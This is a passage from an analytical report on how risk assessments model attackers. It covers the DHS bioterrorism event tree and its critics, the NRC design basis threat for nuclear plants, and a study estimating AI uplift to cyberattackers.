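The list of attempts is also incomplete. The Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks. In 1993 neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the sect's buildings, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. In Oregon, only a later criminal investigation established that the commune had caused the outbreak. Other failed attacks have probably gone unnoticed, which would make the true success rate lower than the known cases suggest. Olson raises the opposite possibility, that some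 of Aum's releases caused illnesses that doctors attributed to other causes.

This evidence describes attackers without AI, most of them working in the 1980s and 1990s. It can inform a baseline for 2026 if we allow for three decades of better equipment and easier access to information. It can't show the most that an attacker with a model could do, because the model changes the conditions under which the earlier attackers failed. Aum's history shows the danger of extrapolating from past failures. Its attempts at mass murder with biological and chemical weapons killed nobody from 1990 until the spring of 1994, and an analyst who knew all about them could reasonably have called the sect incompetent before it killed seven people in Matsumoto that June.

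## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and its critics

Too few bioterrorist attacks have occurred to calculate the likelihood of another from past frequency, so the US government asked experts to estimate it. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, issued in April 2004, called for an assessment of biological threats every two years to guide biodefense spending. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) hired Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, and completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. The report is secret, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from a dispute between DHS and the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that DHS had asked to review the method. They disagreed most about how to represent the attacker.

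### How the event tree worked

Battelle took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear reactor safety, where engineers break a possible accident into a sequence of events and estimate the probability of each. The bioterrorism version covered 28 biological agents and had 17 stages, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 review. Twelve stages represented the attacker's decisions, such as how often to attack, what kind of target and which agent to choose, and how to obtain the agent. The other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack.

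Every branch had a probability, including those that represented decisions. A path through all the stages was a scenario, and its probability was the product of the probabilities along the path. Separate models estimated how many people each scenario would kill. DHS multiplied each scenario's probability by its estimated deaths to get expected deaths, then added these up over all scenarios with the same agent to get that agent's risk. A single agent could have more than 35 million scenarios. Once an attacker had chosen the agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and might kill tens of thousands of people. Finally, DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 risks added up to 1, and ranked the agents.

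Most of the experts who supplied the probabilities worked for Battelle. For each branch, a group of them agreed on an expected value and usually on a range around it. The choice of agent combined two opinions, according to briefing slides that DHS (2008) later released. Intelligence analysts made a rough ranking of the agents, based mainly on "familiarity", and Battelle scored them on properties such as lethality. The formula was

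selection probability = (analysts' score)^0.6 × (Battelle's score)^0.4.

If the analysts thought one agent was twice as likely to be chosen as another, but Battelle scored it half as high, its selection probability was about 15% higher than the other's (2^0.6 × 0.5^0.4 ≈ 1.15). Familiarity therefore counted somewhat more than suitability. Three of the 28 agents had about 80% of the selection probability. The reviewers wanted DHS to show these probabilities next to the ranking, since an agent might rank high mainly because the experts expected attackers to choose it.

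### The attackers in the tree

Battelle used four categories of attacker: an international terrorist group, a state-supported group, a domestic group such as a paramilitary organization, and an individual or small group. It described each by technical capabilities, money, motivation and past activity, and used international historical data and intelligence to estimate how often each would begin an attack. The last category includes both novices and skilled individuals, so a novice who became skilled, perhaps with help from an AI model, would stay in the same category.

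The type of attacker influenced the choice of target, the level of technology and the amount of agent produced. But the reviewers' table of the tree's dependencies shows that the choice of agent depended only on the target, and the method of obtaining it depended only on the agent. A lone individual and a state-supported group that had picked the same kind of target were therefore equally likely to choose any given agent and to try any given method of obtaining it, such as theft. This is hard to believe, since state support is valuable largely because it gives attackers options that others lack. The next stage partly compensated by making the chance of failing to obtain the agent depend on the attacker, so attackers who had made unsuitable choices could fail at that point.

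The main ranking added up the risk from all four attackers, so readers could not tell from it whether an agent ranked high because of frequent attempts by individuals or rare attempts by a state-supported group. These two threats call for different defenses.

### The committee's verdict

The committee called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report. In the final report, the National Academies recommended that nobody use the assessment "as a basis for decision making" until DHS corrected the deficiencies, and advised against extending it to chemical and radioactive threats.

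The committee's main objection was that DHS treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like earthquakes or valve failures. It argued that the analysis should produce the probability that an attacker chooses a course of action, but DHS had asked experts to supply it at the start. Suppose scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was far deadlier than they had thought. In DHS's model, expected deaths from that agent would rise, but the probability that a terrorist would choose it would stay the same.

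*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five committee members, uses the September 11 attacks as an example. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda's choice of the World Trade Center as a target and planes as weapons, and that multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it looks because any particular plot is improbable in advance, and the tree added up millions of them, so a small number for one path does not make the total small. A model in which Al-Qaeda maximizes damage would also have missed the attack unless someone had thought to list airliners among the weapons. The committee's criticism of the experts' fixed probabilities is stronger, because those probabilities could not respond to new defenses or new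 knowledge.

The committee also thought the assessment needlessly complex. The experts had given a range for each probability, and Battelle drew 500 samples from those ranges, but only the average affects expected deaths. If the experts think a probability is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, expected deaths come out the same as if they had said 30%. DHS replied that without the ranges its leaders would have taken the ranking as firm. Both sides have a point, because the ranges don't change expected deaths but are needed to show whether two agents could easily swap places in the ranking.

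The DHS report's formula for the expected number of successful attacks was wrong. If an attacker who has succeeded once succeeds in each further attack with probability λ, the expected number is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. For the same λ, the report's formula gave 1.25, and DHS's correction gave 91. The committee wanted to drop repeat attacks from the model, because every other probability in the tree would also change after a first attack.

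Its third complaint was that the assessment did little to help anyone manage the risk. If cheap detectors and quick quarantines cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the results would change, because DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total. For the same reason, nobody could compare the results with a catastrophic threshold. An agent can account for half the total risk whether the total is ten deaths a year or ten thousand. DHS did produce a separate ranking for attacks above a certain number of deaths, and curves showing how often attacks would exceed any given toll, so the assessment contained some of what such a comparison needs.

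### Two agents and two attackers

To represent an adaptive attacker, the committee proposed modeling attackers' choices as decisions instead of assigning them probabilities. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes the version closest to the original tree, in which the attacker takes whichever branch leads to the most expected damage. Events the attacker cannot control, such as discovery by the police, keep their probabilities.

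Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, developed the idea further with two colleagues at the US Military Academy. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a model in which the defender moves first, the attacker responds and the defender then limits the damage. The paper uses made-up data, so its results illustrate the method but are not evidence about real biological agents.

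A smaller example, also with invented numbers, shows how the ranking can change. In it, a skilled individual and an organized group each make one attempt. Agent X is easier to use, while agent Y is difficult but can kill thousands.

| Attacker | Agent | Chance of success | Deaths if successful | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled individual | X | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Skilled individual | Y | 0.001 | 5,000 | 5 |
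| Organized group | X | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Organized group | Y | 0.2 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose experts judge that both attackers would choose X, the more familiar agent, 95% of the time. Expected deaths are then 0.95 × (10 + 100) = 104.5 from X and 0.05 × (5 + 1,000) = 50.25 from Y, so X ranks first. If each attacker instead chooses the agent that would kill more people on average in their hands, the individual still picks X but the group picks Y. Expected deaths from X fall to 10 and those from Y rise to 1,000, so Y ranks first.

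The group might also want to kill as many people as possible but misjudge its chances. If it believes Y would succeed only 1% of the time, it expects 50 deaths from Y and 100 from X, so it chooses X.

The next table compares the three assumptions. Its last two columns show how many expected deaths a defense would prevent if this cut the deaths from one agent by 95% and the attackers could see the defense.

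| How attackers choose | Expected deaths from X | Expected deaths from Y | Prevented by defending against X | Prevented by defending against Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities from experts | 104.5 | 50.25 | 99 | 48 |
| Most deaths, well informed | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 900 |
| Most deaths, but the group underrates Y | 110 | 0 | −895 | 0 |

A government that trusts the fixed probabilities will defend against X and expect to prevent 99 deaths. If the attackers are well informed, the defense prevents only five. If the attackers are the group that underrates Y, the defense raises expected deaths from 110 to 1,005, because it pushes them toward Y, which works far better than they had expected.

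The assumption about choice also changes the chance that these attackers carry out an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Before any new defense, that chance is about 1% with fixed probabilities, 20% with well-informed attackers and zero with the mistaken group. The attackers' skills and resources are the same in all three cases, so knowing only an attacker's skill, money and staff is not enough to determine the risk.

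### DHS's reply

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review and rejected its advice to stop using the assessment. DHS's best argument was that the committee assumed an attacker who knows too much. Someone who always picks the most damaging attack must be able to predict the damage, and DHS noted that even the US government could not always do so after a decade of sophisticated modeling. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which nobody had. Aum Shinrikyo's experience supports DHS on this point, since the group spent years on biological weapons that hurt nobody.

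The committee had admitted that its approach was conservative. If terrorists pursue some aim other than killing people, fewer people will die than the model predicts, and the committee considered that an acceptable error for a defender. But when the budget is limited, money spent preparing for the worst case is unavailable for other defenses. In the example, defending against Y prevents no deaths as long as the group underrates it, although the defense would be valuable if the group corrected its mistake.

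Some of the disagreement comes from using one model both to estimate what terrorists will probably do and to plan defenses. The estimate has to allow for terrorists' mistakes, but a defense plan may reasonably assume that they will make none. In an appendix to the National Academies review, the developers of another proposed model call the DHS assessment descriptive and their own work prescriptive.

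DHS also denied ignoring the fact that terrorists are intelligent. It said that the analysts who supplied probabilities had considered terrorists' objectives, and that one committee member had agreed at a meeting that an expert could build an attacker's reasoning into a single probability. This is a fair answer for the original estimates, but it doesn't help once the government adds a new defense, because someone then has to ask the analysts for new estimates.

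DHS sent its reply with a letter by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, who had polled seven prominent risk and decision analysts. According to the letter, which DHS published with the slides, five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for studying terrorism. The other two had reservations about using them alone and wanted to add other methods. However, DHS had requested the exercise, and seven hand-picked experts are not a survey of the field. They answered a general question about the method and were not necessarily familiar with the 2006 assessment. Their answers count against the committee's claim that the framework was wrong for terrorism, but they can't show that DHS had applied it well.

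DHS accepted much of the review. It called most of the committee's conclusions actionable and technically supported, agreed that it should model intelligent adversaries better, and planned to start examining other methods in fiscal year 2009. It defended dividing by the total, saying that White House officials had asked for relative risks, and said that the committee had criticized the wrong disease model, one meant for the 2008 assessment.

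It admitted one mathematical mistake, in the formula for repeat attacks, but argued that the mistake canceled out in the relative results. That would be exactly true only if the mistake had multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor. But in the tree, the chance of repeat attacks depended on the type of attacker, and different attackers favored different targets, which indirectly led them to favor different agents. So the mistake may have shifted the ranking of agents a little.

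For the 2008 assessment, DHS corrected the formula, revised its calculation of relative risk, and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. DHS still treated the attacker's decisions as probabilities, and Parnell and colleagues wrote that none of the changes would alter the committee's findings. Inknowvation's *TRAnalyst Terrorism Risk Analyzer* (2009), a description of a DHS research award, still criticizes existing tools for not modeling intelligent adversaries. The award paid for a prototype that would model them.

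DHS's assumption that terrorists would have no sophisticated way to predict the results of an attack was reasonable in 2008, but it may also be out of date. If an AI model gave terrorists even part of that ability, they would become more like the well-informed attackers in the example, without gaining any practical skill. A test of whether novices can carry out laboratory work would not detect this kind of uplift.

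### Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence

The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, where Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, defended the use of probabilities. Steven Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment at DHS. They advocated a common formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The formula closely resembles the one that combines the yearly rate of attempts, the probability of success and the probability that losses cross a threshold, but it uses average losses in place of that last probability.

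Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticized this formula in 2008, partly because people who use it tend to treat the three factors as independent. Suppose an attack is equally likely to come from an amateur, who succeeds 10% of the time and then kills 10 people, or from an expert, who succeeds 90% of the time and then kills 1,000. The average chance of success is 50% and the average toll is 505, so multiplying the averages gives about 253 expected deaths per attack. The correct figure is 0.5 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1,000) = 450.5. Multiplying the averages underestimates expected deaths by almost half because the attackers who succeed more often also kill more people.

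The formula still works in this example. Experts carry out 90% of the successful attacks, so the average toll of a successful attack is 901, and 0.5 × 901 gives the right answer. But different teams often estimate vulnerability and consequences, and if they assume different attackers, the product doesn't describe the risk from either attacker. Calculating the risk separately for each type of attacker, as in the yearly rate formula, avoids this problem.

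The threat also depends on the other two factors, because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed. Guards at one building make an attack there less likely to succeed and, if attackers notice them, less likely to happen. The guards may also make an attack on another building more likely.

Ezell and colleagues had argued that there is "no fundamental difference" between estimating probabilities for terrorism and estimating them for natural or engineered systems. Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had served on the review committee. The paper's simplest counterexample is an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks and always chooses the middle one, so the attack that the experts rank as most likely never happens.

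Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or split the money and cut both to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B.

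Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and if it won't, the attacker uses A instead. Concentrating the money on B saves 540,000 lives in expectation, while spreading it saves 576,000. The defender's probabilities were correct, but they led to the wrong defense because the attacker could learn something the defender did not know.

An attacker who can investigate both plans has a 72% chance of a successful attack, compared with 60% for one who can investigate neither. In the remaining 28% of cases, neither plan would work and the attacker doesn't attack. Brown and Cox conclude that better-informed attackers can be less dangerous and that this case carries the lowest risk, but in their example only the chance of an attempt is lowest. Anyone who judged an AI model's effect by counting attempts could make the same mistake, since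 good advice might persuade some attackers to give up while making the rest more successful.

The dispute did not end the use of the older method, and Ezell and colleagues republished their defense as a book chapter in 2017.

### What is known of real attackers

While the committee thought DHS had modeled terrorists too mechanically, an arms control group in Washington thought DHS paid too little attention to who they were. *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in January 2008, argued that such assessments focus on technology, vulnerabilities and worst cases and give little weight to what is known about actual adversaries' intentions and skills. The Center considered the DHS method a significant computational advance but thought it kept the same focus. It also objected that the results didn't show how much to worry about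 bioterrorism compared with other forms of terrorism or natural disease.

The last objection is sound, because the relative risks of 28 agents don't show how large the total risk is. The charge that DHS ignored real attackers is only partly fair. Battelle did use historical frequencies and intelligence analysts' views, and the analysts' ranking had more weight than Battelle's own in the choice of agent. But views about which agents terrorists find familiar fall well short of showing that a particular group wants one and could use it.

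The committee's remedy would have taken DHS further from what the Center wanted. In the example with two agents, an analyst who follows the committee assigns Y to the organized group because Y would kill the most people. An analyst who follows the Center first asks whether any known group has shown interest in Y and has people who could work with it. The Center's approach is a better way to estimate what will probably happen, provided the intelligence is good. When it is poor, finding no interested group is little reassurance, as the Japanese authorities learned after failing to notice Aum Shinrikyo's first biological attacks.

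## An attacker fixed by regulation: the design basis threat for US nuclear plants

A regulator can avoid estimating the probability of an attack by defining the attacker in regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has done this since the late 1970s. Its "design basis threat" describes an attacker that a licensed power plant must be able to stop, "with high assurance", from causing a dangerous release of radioactive material. The plant's owner does not have to estimate how likely such an attack is or how many people it would kill.

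### The attacker in the regulation

The public description is in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Purpose and scope* reproduces the section as it stood in July 2026. It covers sabotage and the theft of weapons-usable nuclear material. For sabotage, a plant must assume the following attacker.

| Attribute | What the plant must assume |
|---|---|
| Training | Well-trained people, including some with military skills |
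| Determination | Dedicated, and willing to kill or be killed |
| Knowledge | Enough to identify the equipment or locations that matter |
| Organization | One group, several groups, groups acting with individuals, or separate individuals |
| Inside help | A knowledgeable insider who provides information, takes part, or both |
| Weapons and equipment | Hand-held automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents |
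| Vehicles | Land and water vehicles for transport, and vehicle bombs on land or water |
| Cyber means | "A cyber attack" |

The assumed attacker is an organized group with military skills and a helper inside the plant. The public text of the regulation omits the number of attackers, the size of the bombs, the full list of weapons and the weight each person can carry. The NRC gives those details only to plant owners.

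The public descriptions of the saboteur and the thief are almost identical, yet the NRC sets a more demanding threat for sites with weapons-usable material, according to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most of the difference must lie in the number of attackers and their weapons, which are secret.

The entry on cyberattacks is the vaguest. It specifies no level of skill, staff or money, so it could describe any attacker from RAND's OC1 to its OC5.

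### Where the operator's responsibility ends

A second regulation, section 50.13, exempts plant owners from having to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, 1967). NRC officials told GAO that the original worry was a Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida. The NRC's rules for new types of reactor repeat the exemption.

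Together, the two regulations make operators responsible for defending against attackers up to the design basis threat, and the government responsible for defending against anyone stronger, including state programs. This division is practical because a power company cannot run an air force and the law limits what private guards may do. The NRC's commissioners accepted that plants need not "defeat" an attack, because that might require offensive tactics that are illegal for private guards. The guards only have to keep attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

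It is unclear which attackers the exemption covers. An "other person" who is an enemy of the United States could easily be a terrorist, but the NRC did not use the exemption to excuse plants from defending against al-Qaeda. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's association, argued that certain weapons and a large vehicle bomb were signs of an enemy of the United States. On that reading, defending against a terrorist group could become the government's responsibility once the group acquired better weapons, even if its members and aims stayed the same. The commissioners asked their lawyers which factors should decide such cases, and the lawyers wrote an analysis, but GAO found no definition that the commissioners had agreed on.

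The government's share also gets less testing. The NRC checks operators' defenses with mock attacks, but in the exercises GAO described, plants only simulated calling the police and other agencies. Those exercises therefore didn't test whether outside help would arrive in time or be strong enough.

### How the NRC chose the attacker after 2001

The NRC added a vehicle bomb to the design basis threat after the World Trade Center bombing and a driver's intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks, it increased the number of attackers, expanded the list of weapons and raised the maximum size of the vehicle bomb.

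NRC analysts began with intelligence on terrorist attacks worldwide. For each capability, they asked which groups had shown it, how often, in what kind of country and against what kind of target. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but decided that the authorities would be more likely to detect a cell that large before it could attack. They also assumed that several cells like those of September 11 would not all attack one plant. Intelligence officials knew of nothing that contradicted these judgments, but they told GAO that they had little information about threats to nuclear plants.

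GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" but criticized the next step. In January 2003, while still studying the intelligence, the analysts sent a draft to the industry, other federal agencies and state authorities for comment.

| Element | NEI's objection to the draft | Analysts' final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None that GAO reported | Within the range of most known cells | Accepted |
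| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely to be so large, and some sites lacked the land to defend against it | Reduced to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too expensive to defend against, or typical of an enemy of the United States | Removed several | Removed two more |
| Insider who joins the violence | No cost-effective defense | Kept | Kept, but allowed plants to reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring staff |
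| Weight carried by each attacker | None that GAO reported | Based on professional judgment | Reduced |

NEI estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year after that. Extra staff to guard against a violent insider would cost $5 million per site per year, or $325 million a year across the country's 65 sites. By comparison, the industry estimated that it had spent just over $1.2 billion on security improvements since September 11.

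GAO concluded that the NRC had created the appearance of basing the threat on what the industry considered affordable. It noted that the analysts had made changes the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further, calling the industry's influence "inappropriate" in testimony to the House subcommittee whose chairman had requested the report.

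NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis and several rounds of internal review. They had consulted the industry during the analysis instead of afterwards so they could respond quickly to the terrorist threat. The record partly supports them, since the analysts kept the violent insider and one of the weapons over NEI's objections. But the commissioners then removed that weapon, which terrorists had used widely since the 1970s.

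The commissioners gave different reasons for their votes on the two weapons they removed. One thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that terrorists had become more likely to use them, but wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to defend against them. A third, who wanted to keep both, told GAO that he supported one of them because plants could afford to defend against it.

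GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards, but wanted them to state their criteria. The NRC answered that detailed criteria would restrict the commissioners' discretion and that their written votes already explained their reasons. GAO has the better argument, because the public cannot see the details of the assumed attacker, which makes it more important to know how the NRC chose them. The NRC did change who talks to the industry. According to GAO, the analysts now give senior managers their initial assessment before a different branch makes the first evaluation of outside comments.

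The Department of Energy sets its own design basis threat for government sites where saboteurs could release radioactive material. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's to choose the number of attackers, but assumed they would have several weapons that the NRC's attackers did not. Two agencies with similar evidence can therefore require defenses against different attackers. The difference is consistent with GAO's concern about affordability, but it does not prove that cost was the reason.

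### The lawsuit over aircraft

The revised threat left out attacks from the air, even though the September 11 hijackers had used airliners and the planners of those attacks had originally considered nuclear plants as targets. The NRC's analysts had found few cases of terrorists using aircraft to get into a fixed site. The commissioners said defending against an airborne attack was mainly the federal government's job.

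The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and the Californian group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace first sued because the NRC had revised the design basis threat without the public procedure required for new rules. The case ended when the NRC agreed to hold that procedure. In 2005 Congress also ordered a new rule and listed 12 factors for the NRC to consider, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The final rule, in March 2007, added attacks by several groups, waterborne bombs and cyberattacks, but still did not include aircraft.

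The two groups sued again, joined by the State of New York. They argued in their brief that the NRC should not limit the assumed threat to what private guards can reasonably handle. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected the challenge in July 2009, according to ELR's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Courthouse News reported that the judges held that the "adequate protection" required by law does not mean "absolute protection". One judge dissented in part.

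The court's decision makes the exclusion lawful, but the argument about private guards only partly supports it. Although guards cannot shoot down an airliner, an operator may still be able to limit the damage from a crash, and the NRC requires plants to take readily available measures to do so. Plants therefore still have duties relating to aircraft attacks, but because the design basis threat excludes aircraft, they need not show they could withstand such an attack.

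### Testing against a known attacker

Because the assumed attacker is fixed, the NRC can compare plants' defenses and test them with mock attacks. It has run these exercises since 1991, and after September 11 it increased their frequency at each plant from once every eight years to once every three. The mock attackers are limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so a plant that fails to stop them has fallen short of a known standard.

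At one plant that GAO visited, the mock attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises. In two they reached their targets, although problems with the exercise made it unclear whether the guards had stopped them first. The owner spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the NRC judged the defense adequate when it returned. If the regulation had instead told plants to prepare for "sophisticated terrorists", the NRC and the owner would have had no clear way to settle whether the money was needed.

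The same exercises exposed a weakness of the method. Some guards left their posts once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat includes, although a real attack could involve more. Plants also knew the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead, and the mock attack usually began soon after the agreed starting time. An adaptive attacker would look for ways to depart from the attack described in the regulation, and GAO warned that a plant's ability to defend itself depends largely on how closely a real attack resembles it.

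In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading the mock attacks by 2028 and let operators run them while NRC staff observe (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The NRC will still choose the target, but it will no longer label results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, said that operators know their plants better and that both sides will learn more if nobody is trying to win. He may be right, but plants will be harder to compare without the labels, and operators will help plan the attacks on their own defenses.

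In June the NRC (2026) also proposed to replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", which it considers equivalent, drop the minimum of ten armed responders, and let plants rely on the police for some or all of their armed response. Relying on the police entirely would need the commissioners' approval. The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers drug testing and other matters, to save the industry $557 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman wrote that the "clear objective" was to save owners money and warned that the police might arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists.

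The proposal would keep the design basis threat and also use it to decide which plants are exempt from most of the main rule on physical security. A plant would be exempt if its owner showed that this attacker could not cause a release above a set radiation dose, even with no guards or other active response. The NRC expects mainly new reactor designs to use such alternatives. The assumed attacker would then determine whether those plants need armed guards at all, and assuming one slightly too weak could leave a plant without any.

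### One site and many users

The method would transfer fairly well to protecting an AI model's weights from theft. A developer can guard the computers that hold the weights, much as an operator guards a reactor, and RAND's five levels resemble a series of design basis threats. The method would transfer less well to preventing misuse of a model that the developer has made widely available.

Defenses that stop a trained team with inside help should also stop most weaker intruders, so a plant can prepare for the strongest attacker it is responsible for stopping. An AI developer cannot assume that preparing for the strongest attacker also covers misuse by weaker ones, because its model may help weaker attackers more.

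A plant is also one place with its own guards, while a model can help many attackers at once, against targets that its developer does not protect. Suppose a plant's guards would fail against the design basis attacker 1% of the time, and a model's safeguards also fail 1% of the time. One such team attacking the plant would have a 1% chance of success, but if a thousand people tried to misuse the model, about ten would get the help they wanted.

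## Nine cyberattack models, from amateurs to states

The NRC requires every nuclear power plant to prepare for one assumed attacker. In a study led by the research organization SaferAI, Murray and colleagues instead describe nine, from an amateur fraudster to the top cyber unit of a leading state, and estimate how much damage each kind does in a year with and without AI. The estimates are in dollars, so they can be compared with a catastrophic threshold of $1 billion.

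### The scenarios and the ones left out

Each scenario pairs an attacker on RAND's scale with a type of target and a form of attack.

| Level | Attack | Target | Scale given in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Diverting a company's payments | Small and medium-sized companies, regional banks | Past cases of $470,000 and $2.8 million |
| OC2 | Stealing data for extortion | Health care providers, law firms, schools | No dollar figure |
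| OC2 | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | No dollar figure; most harm comes later, from the buyers |
| OC3 | Knocking services offline | Banks, retailers, telecom companies | Attacks lasting hours to days |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million | Ransom of about $100,000 |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransom of about $1 million |
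| OC4 | Sabotage | A regional electricity utility with about 500,000 customers | Tens of thousands lose power |
| OC4 | Sabotage | A multi-state utility with 7 to 9 million customers | About a million lose power, at a cost of billions |
| OC5 | Espionage | A large defense contractor | Stolen missile and aircraft designs; no dollar figure |

Only the attack on the large utility is meant to cause losses above $1 billion. The amateur cases are far below that. The larger one, a fraud by a couple in California, would have to happen about 360 times to total $1 billion.

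In the table, only attacks by states reach a billion dollars of damage, partly because of how Murray and colleagues chose their scenarios. They do not claim that only states can do this much damage. They listed combinations of attacker, target and attack, then favored common ones and dropped those they considered unrealistic. Their example of an unrealistic scenario is an amateur attacking critical infrastructure, so only states attack the power grid in their scenarios. The ransomware gangs attack companies with revenue of at most $1 billion, which would have to lose at least a year's revenue for the damage to reach $1 billion.

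Their method also has trouble with the scenarios they dropped. It measures uplift mainly as a multiple of the baseline. If no amateur attacks power grids today, the baseline is zero, and no multiple of it describes the change. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of unskilled hackers who target a uranium processing plant. Their method is therefore worst at measuring uplift that gives a weak attacker an entirely new ability.

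### Four factors and nine experts

For each scenario, the study calculates

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

The baseline for the smaller ransomware scenario shows how much judgment goes into these factors. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 700 "affiliates" rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. They assume that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups target companies of the right size, that 40% of those both lock and steal the victim's data, and that 29% of those break in by the method the scenario specifies. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

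Each group makes about 200 attempts a year. That number is a compromise between several estimates, including 150 based on how much work ten people can do and 350 based on known numbers of victims. The estimate of 350 mistakenly treats an affiliate as one person and multiplies by ten to get a group, although the count of attackers treats many affiliates as whole groups. If the victim numbers already cover whole groups, the estimate falls to 35. Murray and colleagues gave more weight to the 150, which limits the effect of the error, but their final range of 75 to 500 excludes 35.

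An attack has to pass eleven steps. The study treats two as certain and estimates a most likely success rate of 50% to 90% for each of the other nine, which multiply to 6.4%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would then carry out about 128 successful attacks a year. If 30% of victims pay $100,000, the gangs collect $3.8 million. That may be an overestimate, since the study also reports that average payments to affiliates of LockBit, a well-known ransomware operation, fell to about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025, after a police operation against it. The damage also includes recovery costs and lost business. For the total to reach $1 billion a year, each successful attack would have to cause an average of nearly $8 million in damage, at companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

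The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to help estimate what AI changes, and nine agreed. The experts looked at tasks from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and estimated each factor assuming that criminals had an AI able to do a given task. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

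One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the nine experts covered only the smaller ransomware scenario. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five fictional specialists. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the experts' estimates over many runs. Each run picked one expert, drew a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Together, the runs gave a spread of possible yearly damage. Because each run used only one expert, a pessimist's high estimates were multiplied together, which widened the spread.

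The width of a range can matter more than the best guess. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the study uses a distribution with the mean

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose a baseline estimate of the number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 55, with a mean of 16. An estimator thinks AI will raise the most likely number to 11, but gives a range of only 6 to 16. The mean falls to 11, so AI appears to reduce the risk even though the estimator's best guess went up.

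### Which attackers gained

With the best AI models of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against larger companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The experts also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, which pulled the averages down. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that AI does not help states.

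The seven-out-of-nine figure is also less informative than it sounds, because Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

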